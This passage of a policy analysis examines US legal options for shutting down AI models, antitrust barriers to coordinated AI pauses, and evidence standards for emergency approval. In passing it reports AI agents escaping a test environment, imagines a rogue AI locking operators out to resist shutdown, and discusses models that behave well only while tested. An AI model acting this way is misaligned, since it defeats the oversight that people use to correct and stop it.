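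The agency would also have options between leaving a model alone and switching it off. For a narrow jailbreak, Rasser would require a patch and closer monitoring. For a moderate risk of misuse, the agency could limit the number of users and require more detailed logs. If a model had a dangerous ability and weak safeguards, the agency could restrict it until the developer fixed the safeguards. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. On the public evidence, Fable belonged near the bottom of this scale, and the filter Anthropic eventually added is roughly what Rasser would have required.

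His agency would also be better insulated from politics than the Commerce Secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the June letter arrived, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rasser doesn't claim the order was retaliation, but he thinks even a justified order needed a process people could trust.

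| Route | Who decides | What triggers it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | Commerce Secretary | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Until further notice |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA | A serious incident that has already occurred | No end date |
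| Rasser's proposal | Independent agency | Credible, acute threat | Temporary order; written decision within 30 days |

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators also considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A power to block releases might not have covered Fable, which was already in public use when the government acted.

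None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both appear to be waiting for a vote in the House. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

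On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for broader bipartisan legislation, announced in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This newer effort may carry over into the next Congress, but it has no legal text yet to test against a case like Fable's.

### Stopping a model too soon

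Critics of an emergency power worry that officials would use it on weak evidence. Anthropic argued in June that applying the government's standard to every company would halt almost all new releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. An official who leaves a dangerous model running may be blamed for a disaster, while a needless shutdown mostly hurts the company and its users. This imbalance pushes officials towards caution, as it does reviewers of new products.

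Section 8 would only partly correct for this. The chance to fix a problem before an order takes effect would help, as would the ban on repeating a provisional order without new facts. But there would be no ordinary court review in the first 45 days, so officials could impose a costly shutdown on weak evidence and lift it before a judge saw the case. Letting a judge suspend a provisional order that had no plausible evidence would reduce that risk without delaying the order.

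Some critics argue that shutdown systems could themselves cause a disaster. The *Washington Examiner*'s "An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it" (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The company then couldn't carry out an emergency order. Attackers could also target the required shutdown system to switch off a model that hospitals or banks were using.

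Both risks are real, but they are reasons to build the shutdown system carefully, with controls that the model can't reach. Companies already need a way to switch off their own models, and attackers can already target it. Under either bill, officials would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so the government would not have direct control of the shutdown system.

### The people who rely on the model

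A shutdown also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and some businesses had built products on it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also cut off security teams, including some in allied countries. If the hospital repair agent described earlier ran on a model that suddenly went offline, it could stop halfway through a repair and leave the system worse than before.

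The AI Kill Switch Act deals with the harm a shutdown could cause more directly than the FRONTIER Act. In writing its shutdown rules, CISA would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. A company under an order would also have to notify its users where practicable. Section 8 would let the secretary make exceptions for particular users, but it wouldn't require the secretary to weigh the harm from a shutdown.

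Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout June, so most customers could switch to another model, even if it was less capable. To make switching more reliable, a law could require developers to keep a fallback ready and give hospitals and other essential services a short transition period. Officials would need the power to skip that period, because a few more hours of access could be too long if the model was attacking a hospital.

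### A push towards Chinese models

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the lesson for foreign buyers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the government's willingness to remove the country's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" had undermined its own programme to promote AI exports. Foreign buyers can avoid this risk by downloading an open Chinese model and running it on their own computers, where American officials cannot switch it off.

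This could make an emergency power less effective as well as more expensive. If users responded to a shutdown by moving to a Chinese model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards, the danger would remain. Section 8 has the same difficulty with open American models. It would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, but probably not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the files.

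Rasser takes the concern about China seriously but draws the opposite conclusion. Officials can already shut a model down without warning, so refusing to write a law doesn't protect foreign buyers. He argues that buyers could plan around a scheduled review and a published procedure, and might even treat a US security certificate as a reason to buy. That is plausible for a bank or a government ministry, which already deals with audits, but less convincing for a small company that cares mainly about price and may already find Chinese models cheaper.

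### A threshold that is too high

Section 8 could also leave officials unable to stop a model that should be stopped. Suppose a model was helping criminals shut down regional hospital networks, and officials expected each attack to kill or seriously injure 20 people and cause $300 million in damage. Ten such attacks would be a national disaster, but officials might not be able to issue an order because only the harm from a single incident counts under the bill.

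Supporters of a high threshold can answer that a lower one would have made the June order easier to justify, because every model has jailbreaks and many jailbreaks could contribute to some crime. Officials could also still use other laws against lesser dangers, since the FRONTIER Act would replace those laws only where officials were acting on an imminent catastrophic risk. But those laws include export controls, and the bill's supporters want to stop officials from improvising with them.

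The AI Kill Switch Act has a much lower threshold, ten deaths or $100 million, but officials could not act on that kind of harm until it had happened. The FRONTIER Act would let them act earlier, but only for much greater harm. In the hospital example, the FRONTIER Act might never apply, and the AI Kill Switch Act could apply only after the first attack had done its damage.

Congress could avoid that choice by requiring stronger evidence for more drastic remedies, as Rasser proposes. Officials could require a new filter or tighter monitoring within days if they had credible evidence of a serious misuse risk, but they would still need evidence of a catastrophe to order a full shutdown. In the hospital example, the developer would have to block the criminals' technique as soon as officials had credible evidence of it, and everyone else could keep using the model.

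## Would antitrust relief speed cooperation on safety?

An emergency order can stop one company's model while its competitors carry on. Many people in the industry would rather see the leading developers slow down together. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law. If fear of breaking it stops the companies from cooperating, the law is delaying a safety measure, and an emergency waiver could help.

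### Why a pause could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se" and won't consider any justification. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output, because rivals that all make less of something can charge more for it.

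A coordinated pause is an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products for a while, so a court could see it as a limit on output and condemn it per se, as Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* He quotes a 1984 Supreme Court decision on televised college football, which described output limits as ordinarily illegal per se. AI companies could cite the same decision, because the Court applied the rule of reason anyway. It reasoned that a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some rules, though it still ruled against the colleges' association.

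Courts might strike down an agreement among AI developers to pause even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good, and that judges couldn't make an exception for an industry that thought competition too dangerous.

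Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers must also consider the years of litigation before any such ruling. Customers could bring class actions and claim triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government approved of the pause.

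### Pausing alone, through an auditor or by contract

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

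If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. Companies already do this on a small scale. OpenAI paused training in September after its agents again escaped a test environment, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

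These pauses are short because a company that stops for longer expects its rivals to overtake it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times the 14 days his company has adopted alone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) called the 14-day promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

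In another version of the scheme, each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend because no company has promised anything directly to a rival. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, and courts sometimes find an illegal agreement among competitors who dealt only with a common partner, if each joined knowing the others would too.

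The riskiest version is a binding pact among the companies. Suppose four developers agree to stop training for 90 days whenever a model fails a test. Each will want written notice of any failure, inspectors in the others' data centres and a penalty for anyone who restarts early, because otherwise nobody could trust the deal. A plaintiff could then use the notices, inspection reports and penalty clause to prove in court that the agreement existed and what its terms were. The companies could make the pact harder to prove by leaving its terms vague, but that would also make cheating easier.

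### The seven-day review of 2020

A company that is unsure whether a joint project is legal can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", which states whether the department intends to challenge the project. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for enforcing antitrust law, offers similar advisory opinions. Both often take months. On March 24, 2020, the two agencies promised to answer pandemic requests about public health and safety within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

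The Justice Department issued its first letter under this procedure on April 4, allowing five medical suppliers, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to work with the government to find and distribute protective equipment. Later letters covered a drug distributor, pork producers who wanted to share advice on killing hogs that closed slaughterhouses couldn't take, and six drug companies that planned to exchange information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. None of these projects involved rivals agreeing to hold back a product.

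The agencies could offer AI companies the same deadline without a new law. That deadline would suit requests to share safety test results or warning signs of an attack. But a letter gives only the department's present intentions and doesn't bind customers or state governments, so a company with a favorable letter could still face a class action.

### How a section 708 agreement works

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) offers stronger protection. The act is better known for its power to compel companies, but this section lets them cooperate voluntarily under government supervision. The process has five main steps:

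1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.
2. The official in charge gets the attorney general's permission to consult the industry. The attorney general must first consult the head of the FTC.
3. Officials and companies draft the agreement at meetings that the government announces, chairs and records.
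4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose.
5. The companies carry out the agreement, usually through more detailed "plans of action", while the Justice Department and the FTC monitor them. It lapses after five years unless officials renew it.

Companies can suggest an agreement, but the government has to initiate it. Companies that take part get a defence against federal or state antitrust claims, including claims by customers. To use it, a company has to prove that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement. It loses the defence if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

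The process can be slow. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's pandemic agreement, which covered the production and distribution of medical supplies, took effect in August 2020, five months after President Trump declared a national emergency. The first plan of action, for protective equipment, followed in December, eight months after the five suppliers received their business review letter.

The Energy Department runs a consortium of nuclear companies under section 708. In April 2026 the government approved an updated agreement that lets them cooperate on every stage of the fuel supply, from mining uranium to recycling used fuel, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement*.

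On June 11 President Trump signed a memorandum that invoked the Defense Production Act for munitions suppliers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, saying that voluntary agreements would let companies "essentially collude". He wants to bring 10 to 12 makers of rocket motors into one room to discuss the market. He had been pushing for this for nine months before the president signed, and the companies still needed an approved agreement after that.

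### Whether section 708 could cover a pause

Sharing safety information would fit section 708 fairly easily. If attackers were using AI models against power companies, for instance, AI developers could compare what they had seen and agree on how to detect such attacks. That would help protect critical infrastructure, which the act counts as national defence.

A pause is harder to fit under section 708 because all three of these agreements aim to increase supply, though the section does not explicitly ban limiting output. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects some antitrust protection but excludes output limits, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

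The best candidate for antitrust relief would be a short delay with a specific purpose. Suppose two companies have each built a model that can break into widely used industrial software. They might agree to hold both models back for 60 days while power and water companies install fixes. An official could plausibly certify the delay as protection for critical infrastructure, and the attorney general could conclude that sharing information alone wouldn't be enough.

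An open-ended halt to training would be much harder to justify. The attorney general would have to explain why a shorter delay wouldn't be enough, and another official would have to certify that reducing AI development was necessary for national defence. The present administration has told the Pentagon nearly the opposite. Even a sympathetic government would probably need months to complete the process, unless it had drafted the agreement before the emergency.

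### The waiver dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic's chief executive proposed on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". He wrote that the government didn't have to take part in the companies' talks but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

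Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but didn't think the companies needed to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin the work. His position is easy to defend for measures each company can take alone, and Amodei acted on the same view when he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Altman's position is riskier when applied to limits on the pace of development.

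Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the country. According to Fortune, they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on September 12, when Altman and the leaders of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They claim that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

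According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't mind the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to "collective restraint". As early evidence of coordination, they cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several companies, about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

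The case is less than three months old, and no court appears to have ruled on whether there was an agreement. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove one, since praising a rival's essay isn't the same as promising to follow it. But the companies now have to defend themselves over public statements before anyone has signed a pact, and a business review letter wouldn't have prevented the lawsuit.

The administration reacted coldly to Amodei's request. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*), though he was giving a personal view and didn't name Anthropic. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*,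 which also described the exemption they wanted as "broad". Some senators, however, had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. Several recommended business review letters, and one of them asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

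In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Ferguson voted against withdrawing them, so he may be more open to new guidance than his comments on exemptions suggest. The agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement, and several groups want it to cover AI safety.

### Keeping a waiver from covering collusion

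Suppose three AI companies have each built a cheaper model that would cut into sales of their expensive ones. They agree to hold the new models back for six months of "safety testing". Customers keep paying the old prices, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the tests needed six months or two weeks. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

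A bill that two senators and two representatives introduced in July, with one sponsor from each party in each chamber, tries to prevent this. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information, help each other or coordinate delays to deal with six kinds of risk. These include weapons development, serious threats to critical infrastructure and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors helped develop an earlier version of the proposal, describes its conditions:

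- A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address one of the listed risks.
- It would need internal controls on other uses of the information it received.
- Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they coordinated a delay.
- The department could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law, and even good-faith conduct that was likely to increase the risk.

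According to the paper, these conditions make abuse highly unlikely. That seems too confident for coordinated delays, because the department would receive notice of a delay but wouldn't have to approve it. The good-faith rule could also deter honest companies. Almost any joint delay helps a company that has fallen behind, so a plaintiff could nearly always point to a commercial motive.

Felstead suggests a different safeguard, an amendment to the research law that would permit output limits tied to a specific danger, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. The time limit would be especially useful because the three companies with cheaper models would have to justify any extension beyond the first few weeks, by which time they should have test results.

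### Where the law is causing delay

The best evidence of delay concerns "distillation", or copying a model by training another on its answers. According to Just Security, Chinese developers have used deceptive accounts to do this on an industrial scale. Stopping them is partly a safety measure, because the copies often lack the original's safeguards and anyone can download them.

American companies could spot more of this copying by sharing information about suspicious accounts and network addresses. Six of them already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation" about how to counter it. He said distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12 to 18 months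 down to 4 to 6 months.

Meserole speaks for companies that would profit from keeping that lead. Still, in his testimony he describes a specific discussion that he says hasn't taken place because of antitrust law. Some of the sharing is probably legal already, so clear guidance might be enough to get it started. The government took this approach to cybersecurity in 2014, stating that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of threat information. Companies still worried about private lawsuits, and 20 months later Congress passed a law protecting them.

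There is less evidence that antitrust law delays joint safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead (2025) suggests in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust fears may have been the reason, though the companies could also have been protecting trade secrets. Felstead also reports that the Frontier Model Forum's members have had an agreement to share some safety information since March 2025. In late September 2026, six companies joined President Trump in signing an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

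Antitrust law could also stop companies from agreeing to give the government more time with their unreleased models. The voluntary review lasts up to 30 days, and a company that offered 90 days might lose customers to one that didn't. This is plausible, but no company seems to have said publicly that it dropped such a plan on legal advice.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a pause, but antitrust relief wouldn't produce one soon. The companies haven't agreed on what would trigger a pause, what would end it or how they would check on each other. Some of these questions may be unsettled partly because competitors are afraid to discuss them, which is a good argument for protecting those conversations first, as Amodei originally asked. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants a slower pace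 instead.

His November essay discusses legislation, including limits on how quickly companies may use AI to build better AI. Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies aren't conspiring when they obey a law.

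## How much evidence is enough in an emergency?

Officials who decide whether to allow an unreviewed AI system in a crisis can mistakenly release a harmful system or withhold a useful one. Supporters of fast-track powers worry more about withholding useful systems, while critics worry more about releasing harmful ones. Neither side usually says how much harm it expects from each mistake. For medicines, economists and statisticians have estimated the harm from both and worked out how the standard of proof should change with the severity of the disease.

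### Error rates for medicines

A regulator can mistakenly approve an ineffective drug or reject an effective one. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. In a trial of a given size, making one less likely makes the other more likely. A regulator could avoid every false approval by rejecting every drug, but patients would lose the effective ones. By convention, a trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease.

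Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be if the aim is to do patients the least total harm. The model, set out in an earlier working paper with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), assumes that half of the drugs entering a final trial work and the rest only cause side effects. A false approval exposes every patient with the disease to the side effects, and a false rejection leaves every patient without a treatment that works. Larger trials lead to fewer mistakes, but they give more participants the worse treatment and delay a good drug for everyone else.

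The working paper measures both harms on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Side effects score 0.07 for every drug. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so on this scale missing a good drug for it is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. Prostate cancer scores only 0.05, partly because good treatments already exist.

In the final version, the best false-approval rate for pancreatic cancer was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard is too loose for that disease. The working paper covers 25 leading causes of death, and its best rates include 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3% for diabetes.

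These rates are easy to misread. In the working paper, 27.9% of useless drugs for pancreatic cancer would pass their trials, but so would almost 99% of good ones. As a result, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless.

In an epidemic, the harm from waiting also changes from week to week. *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks* (Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues, 2020) adds a standard model of how infections spread. A false approval does the most damage early, because people who wrongly believe they are safe stop taking precautions. A correct approval does less good the later it comes, since more people have already fallen ill. The paper counts a death as 100 times as bad as an infection. It also replaces the 50% chance that a product works with estimates from past projects, 23% for treatments and 40% for vaccines.

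| Epidemic | Best false-approval rate, treatment | Best false-approval rate, vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 death rates, each case infects 2 others, 0.1% of people infected at the start | 7.1% | 13.6% |
| Same, but each case infects 4 others | 17.3% | 28.1% |
| Same as the top row, but 0.01% infected at the start | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Same as the top row, but with the death rates of MERS, a much deadlier disease | 35.3% | 64.2% |

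If the trial starts when a tenth as many people are infected, the best rate falls below the usual 2.5%. A government that begins testing early can therefore be strict, which supports the sceptics' argument for preparation.

At 64.2%, the formula allows a trial to pass almost two-thirds of useless vaccines, so it would screen out little more than a third of them. The model produces such numbers partly because the only harm it includes from a false approval is false reassurance, not side effects. That might suit a product that doctors already know is safe, but officials couldn't assume that a new AI agent is safe.

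The FDA has started to accommodate this approach. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), says some trials could set their pass mark to minimize the expected loss from both kinds of error. Conventional trials would keep the 2.5% standard.

### Approving a drug by degrees

*Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) proposes that regulators approve a new drug for a share of patients, rather than for all or none, and change that share as evidence comes in. The method minimizes the largest possible "regret", the gap between the result patients get and the best result they could have had if doctors had known how well the drug works.

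Suppose patients on the existing treatment live an average of 3.5 of the next five years, while the average on the new drug could be anywhere from zero to five. Manski's formula divides the new drug's greatest possible advantage (5 − 3.5 = 1.5 years) by the whole range of uncertainty (5 years), so 30% of patients get the drug.

A year later, 10% of those patients have died. Average survival on the new drug must now be between 0.9 and 4.5 years, and the share of patients given it falls to 28%. As more patients survive, the share rises to 35%, then 50%, then 98%, and everyone gets the drug from the fifth year. If regulators had simply rejected the drug, doctors would have stopped using it and might never have learned that it worked. Manski points out that false rejections are often permanent for this reason.

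He suggests licences that let a company sell a limited quantity of a drug for a limited time while a longer trial continues. The blog Healthcare Economist objected that it is hard to justify limiting a beneficial drug, or selling a potentially harmful one at all. But regulators have to decide before they know whether a drug is beneficial or harmful, and limited use helps them find out.

Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, also want regulators to be able to approve a drug for only some patients while testing continues. They distinguish this from leniency, which means lowering the standard for final approval. Early access may or may not harm society, but leniency always raises the risk of approving a useless drug. They cite a study of 46 uses of cancer drugs that received final approval after an early, conditional approval. For nine of these uses,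 the medical literature contained no statistically significant evidence of benefit.

An emergency route for AI could make the same distinction by letting people use a tool early without lowering the standard for ordinary approval. Otherwise, a tool authorized during a crisis could stay in use without ever meeting that standard.

### A rule for acting before the review ends

The medical models don't give much weight to undoing a mistake, which is sometimes much easier with software than with a drug. A simple rule can include it. Suppose officials can either use a protective measure now or wait for a full review, and assume that the review would catch every fault. The rule needs five numbers:

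- q is the chance that the measure works.
- B is the harm it averts per day if it works.
- D is the number of days the review takes.
- H is the harm it does if it is faulty.
- r is the share of that harm that officials can avoid by withdrawing it.

If the measure works, waiting costs B × D. Benefits after the review don't affect the choice, because people would be using the measure by then either way. If it is faulty, the review would have stopped it, so early use adds harm of H × (1 − r). Weighting each outcome by its probability, officials should use the measure now if:

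q × B × D > (1 − q) × H × (1 − r)

Suppose, with invented numbers and harm in arbitrary units, that the measure faces a 30-day review. It has an 80% chance of working, which would avert 10 units of harm a day, and a 20% chance of being faulty, which would cause 2,000 units of harm. The expected benefit of acting now is 0.8 × 10 × 30 = 240. If withdrawing the measure wouldn't reduce the harm from a fault, the expected harm is 0.2 × 2,000 = 400, and officials should wait. If withdrawal would avoid half of that harm, the expected harm falls to 200, and they should act. Acting now is better whenever withdrawal would avoid more than 40% of the harm.

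The length of the review matters just as much. If the review took 15 days, the benefit of acting early would fall to 120, and officials should wait even if they could avoid half the harm. Speeding up ordinary reviews therefore weakens the case for emergency exceptions.

### Three uses of AI

The next set of numbers is also invented, with a 30-day review in every case.

| Use | q | B | H | r | Expected benefit of acting now | Expected harm | Result |
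|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard update | 0.9 | 5 | 100 | 0.9 | 135 | 1 | Act |
| Repair agent on billing systems | 0.8 | 4 | 300 | 0.8 | 96 | 12 | Act |
| Repair agent on heart monitors | 0.8 | 6 | 1,700 | 0.2 | 144 | 272 | Wait |
| More capable model, open to download | 0.95 | 100 | 100,000 | 0 | 2,850 | 5,000 | Wait |
| More capable model, vetted defenders only | 0.95 | 50 | 100,000 | 0.8 | 1,425 | 1,000 | Act |

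A safeguard update is the easy case because a faulty filter mostly blocks harmless requests, and the company can remove it within minutes. The answer could change if officials relied on the filter to put a dangerous model back online, as they did with Anthropic's Fable in June. A faulty filter would then expose people to everything the model could do, so H would be far larger.

The two repair agent rows add up to the same daily benefit (10) and potential harm (2,000) as the earlier example. If officials had to make one decision for the whole hospital, they would keep the agent out, because the expected harm (284) would exceed the expected benefit (240). If they could decide separately for each system, they could let the agent repair billing systems now and keep it away from heart monitors until the review was over. Requiring a technician's approval, as suggested earlier, might change the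 decision for monitors, because the technician could catch bad repairs before they reached a patient.

For the more capable model, "faulty" means that attackers would gain more from it than defenders. If the company released the files publicly, it could never withdraw them. If it kept the model on its own servers and let in only vetted security teams, fewer defenders would benefit, but the company could cut off anyone who misused the model. Even with restricted access, the decision is close, because officials should wait if the potential harm is 150,000 units instead of 100,000, and nobody can measure such a harm precisely enough to tell the two apart.

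### Where the rule breaks down

The chance that an AI system works, q, is also very hard to estimate. Chaudhuri and colleagues could use the results of past drug projects, but AI repair agents have no such track record. For the most extreme AI risks, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reports that the 25th and 75th percentiles of experts' and forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of about 100. A difference that large would change the decision about the open model. If its chance of being harmful is 5%, the expected harm is 5,000 and officials should wait, but if the chance is 0.05%, the expected harm is 50 and they should release it.

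The standard of proof can change q by changing who applies. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a $10 million trial that passes 80% of good drugs and 5% of useless ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless loses $5 million on average by applying, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. If useless drugs outnumber good ones by 20 to 1, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless. A stricter trial that passed only 0.5% of useless drugs would make applying with one unprofitable again.

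Bates and colleagues direct this argument at the looser standards that Isakov and colleagues recommend. The argument has limits, since companies seldom know for certain that a drug is useless, and lawsuits and reputational damage also discourage bluffing. But an AI fast lane with liability protection modelled on the PREP Act would remove much of the threat of lawsuits. Officials who estimated q from the tools they had seen before the fast lane opened would probably be too optimistic about later ones.

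AI models can also behave differently when someone is testing them, and a model that recognizes a test might behave well only until it ends. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem. A disease can't recognize a trial, but trials still differ from ordinary treatment. Manski argues that these differences cause most mistaken approvals and rejections, and that adding patients wouldn't remove them. For example, a short trial might measure cholesterol when patients care about heart attacks.

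Suppose 80% of repair agents are sound, and a test passes all of those and catches 90% of the faulty ones. An agent that passes has about a 98% chance of being sound. If half of the faulty agents can recognize the test and behave well during it, that chance drops to about 88%. Repeating the test would help little, because those agents would keep passing it.

This also undermines the assumption that a full review catches every fault. If the review would miss the same faults as a quick test, waiting prevents less harm, so the rule leans towards acting now. The calculation is correct, but the faulty agent would be just as dangerous after an ordinary approval, so officials would need to keep monitoring it in use whichever route it had taken.

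Withdrawal only helps if someone notices the fault in time, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in. Switching an agent off also doesn't recover data it has already leaked. Using averages creates a further problem for catastrophic harms. The rule treats a 1% chance of 100,000 units of harm as equal to a certain loss of 1,000, and a government could reasonably reject that equivalence if the larger harm was permanent.

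Attackers, unlike most diseases, study the defence and change their methods. In the earlier example, if they learned to avoid the tool and its daily benefit halved every ten days, the expected benefit over the 30-day review would fall from 240 to about 100. Officials should then wait, even if withdrawing the tool could avoid half the harm. But attackers also improve while defenders wait, which could make an early release more valuable. Officials would have to estimate both effects during the attack.

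### Starting small

Supporters of a fast lane can answer several of these objections by proposing to limit access at first. A few hospitals would use the repair agent, and others would get it only if nothing went wrong. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) similarly find, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, that society should adopt a technology like generative AI gradually while it learns about the risks, typically slowly at first and then faster.

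*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines how a regulator should control a company that may not bear all the harm its technology causes. The company learns about the danger both by expanding the technology's use and by waiting, and it can't reverse an expansion. The best policy in the worst case is a cap on how fast use can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. This holds even if the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how far its interests differ from the public's. Of the policies that do equally well in the worst case, this cap is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

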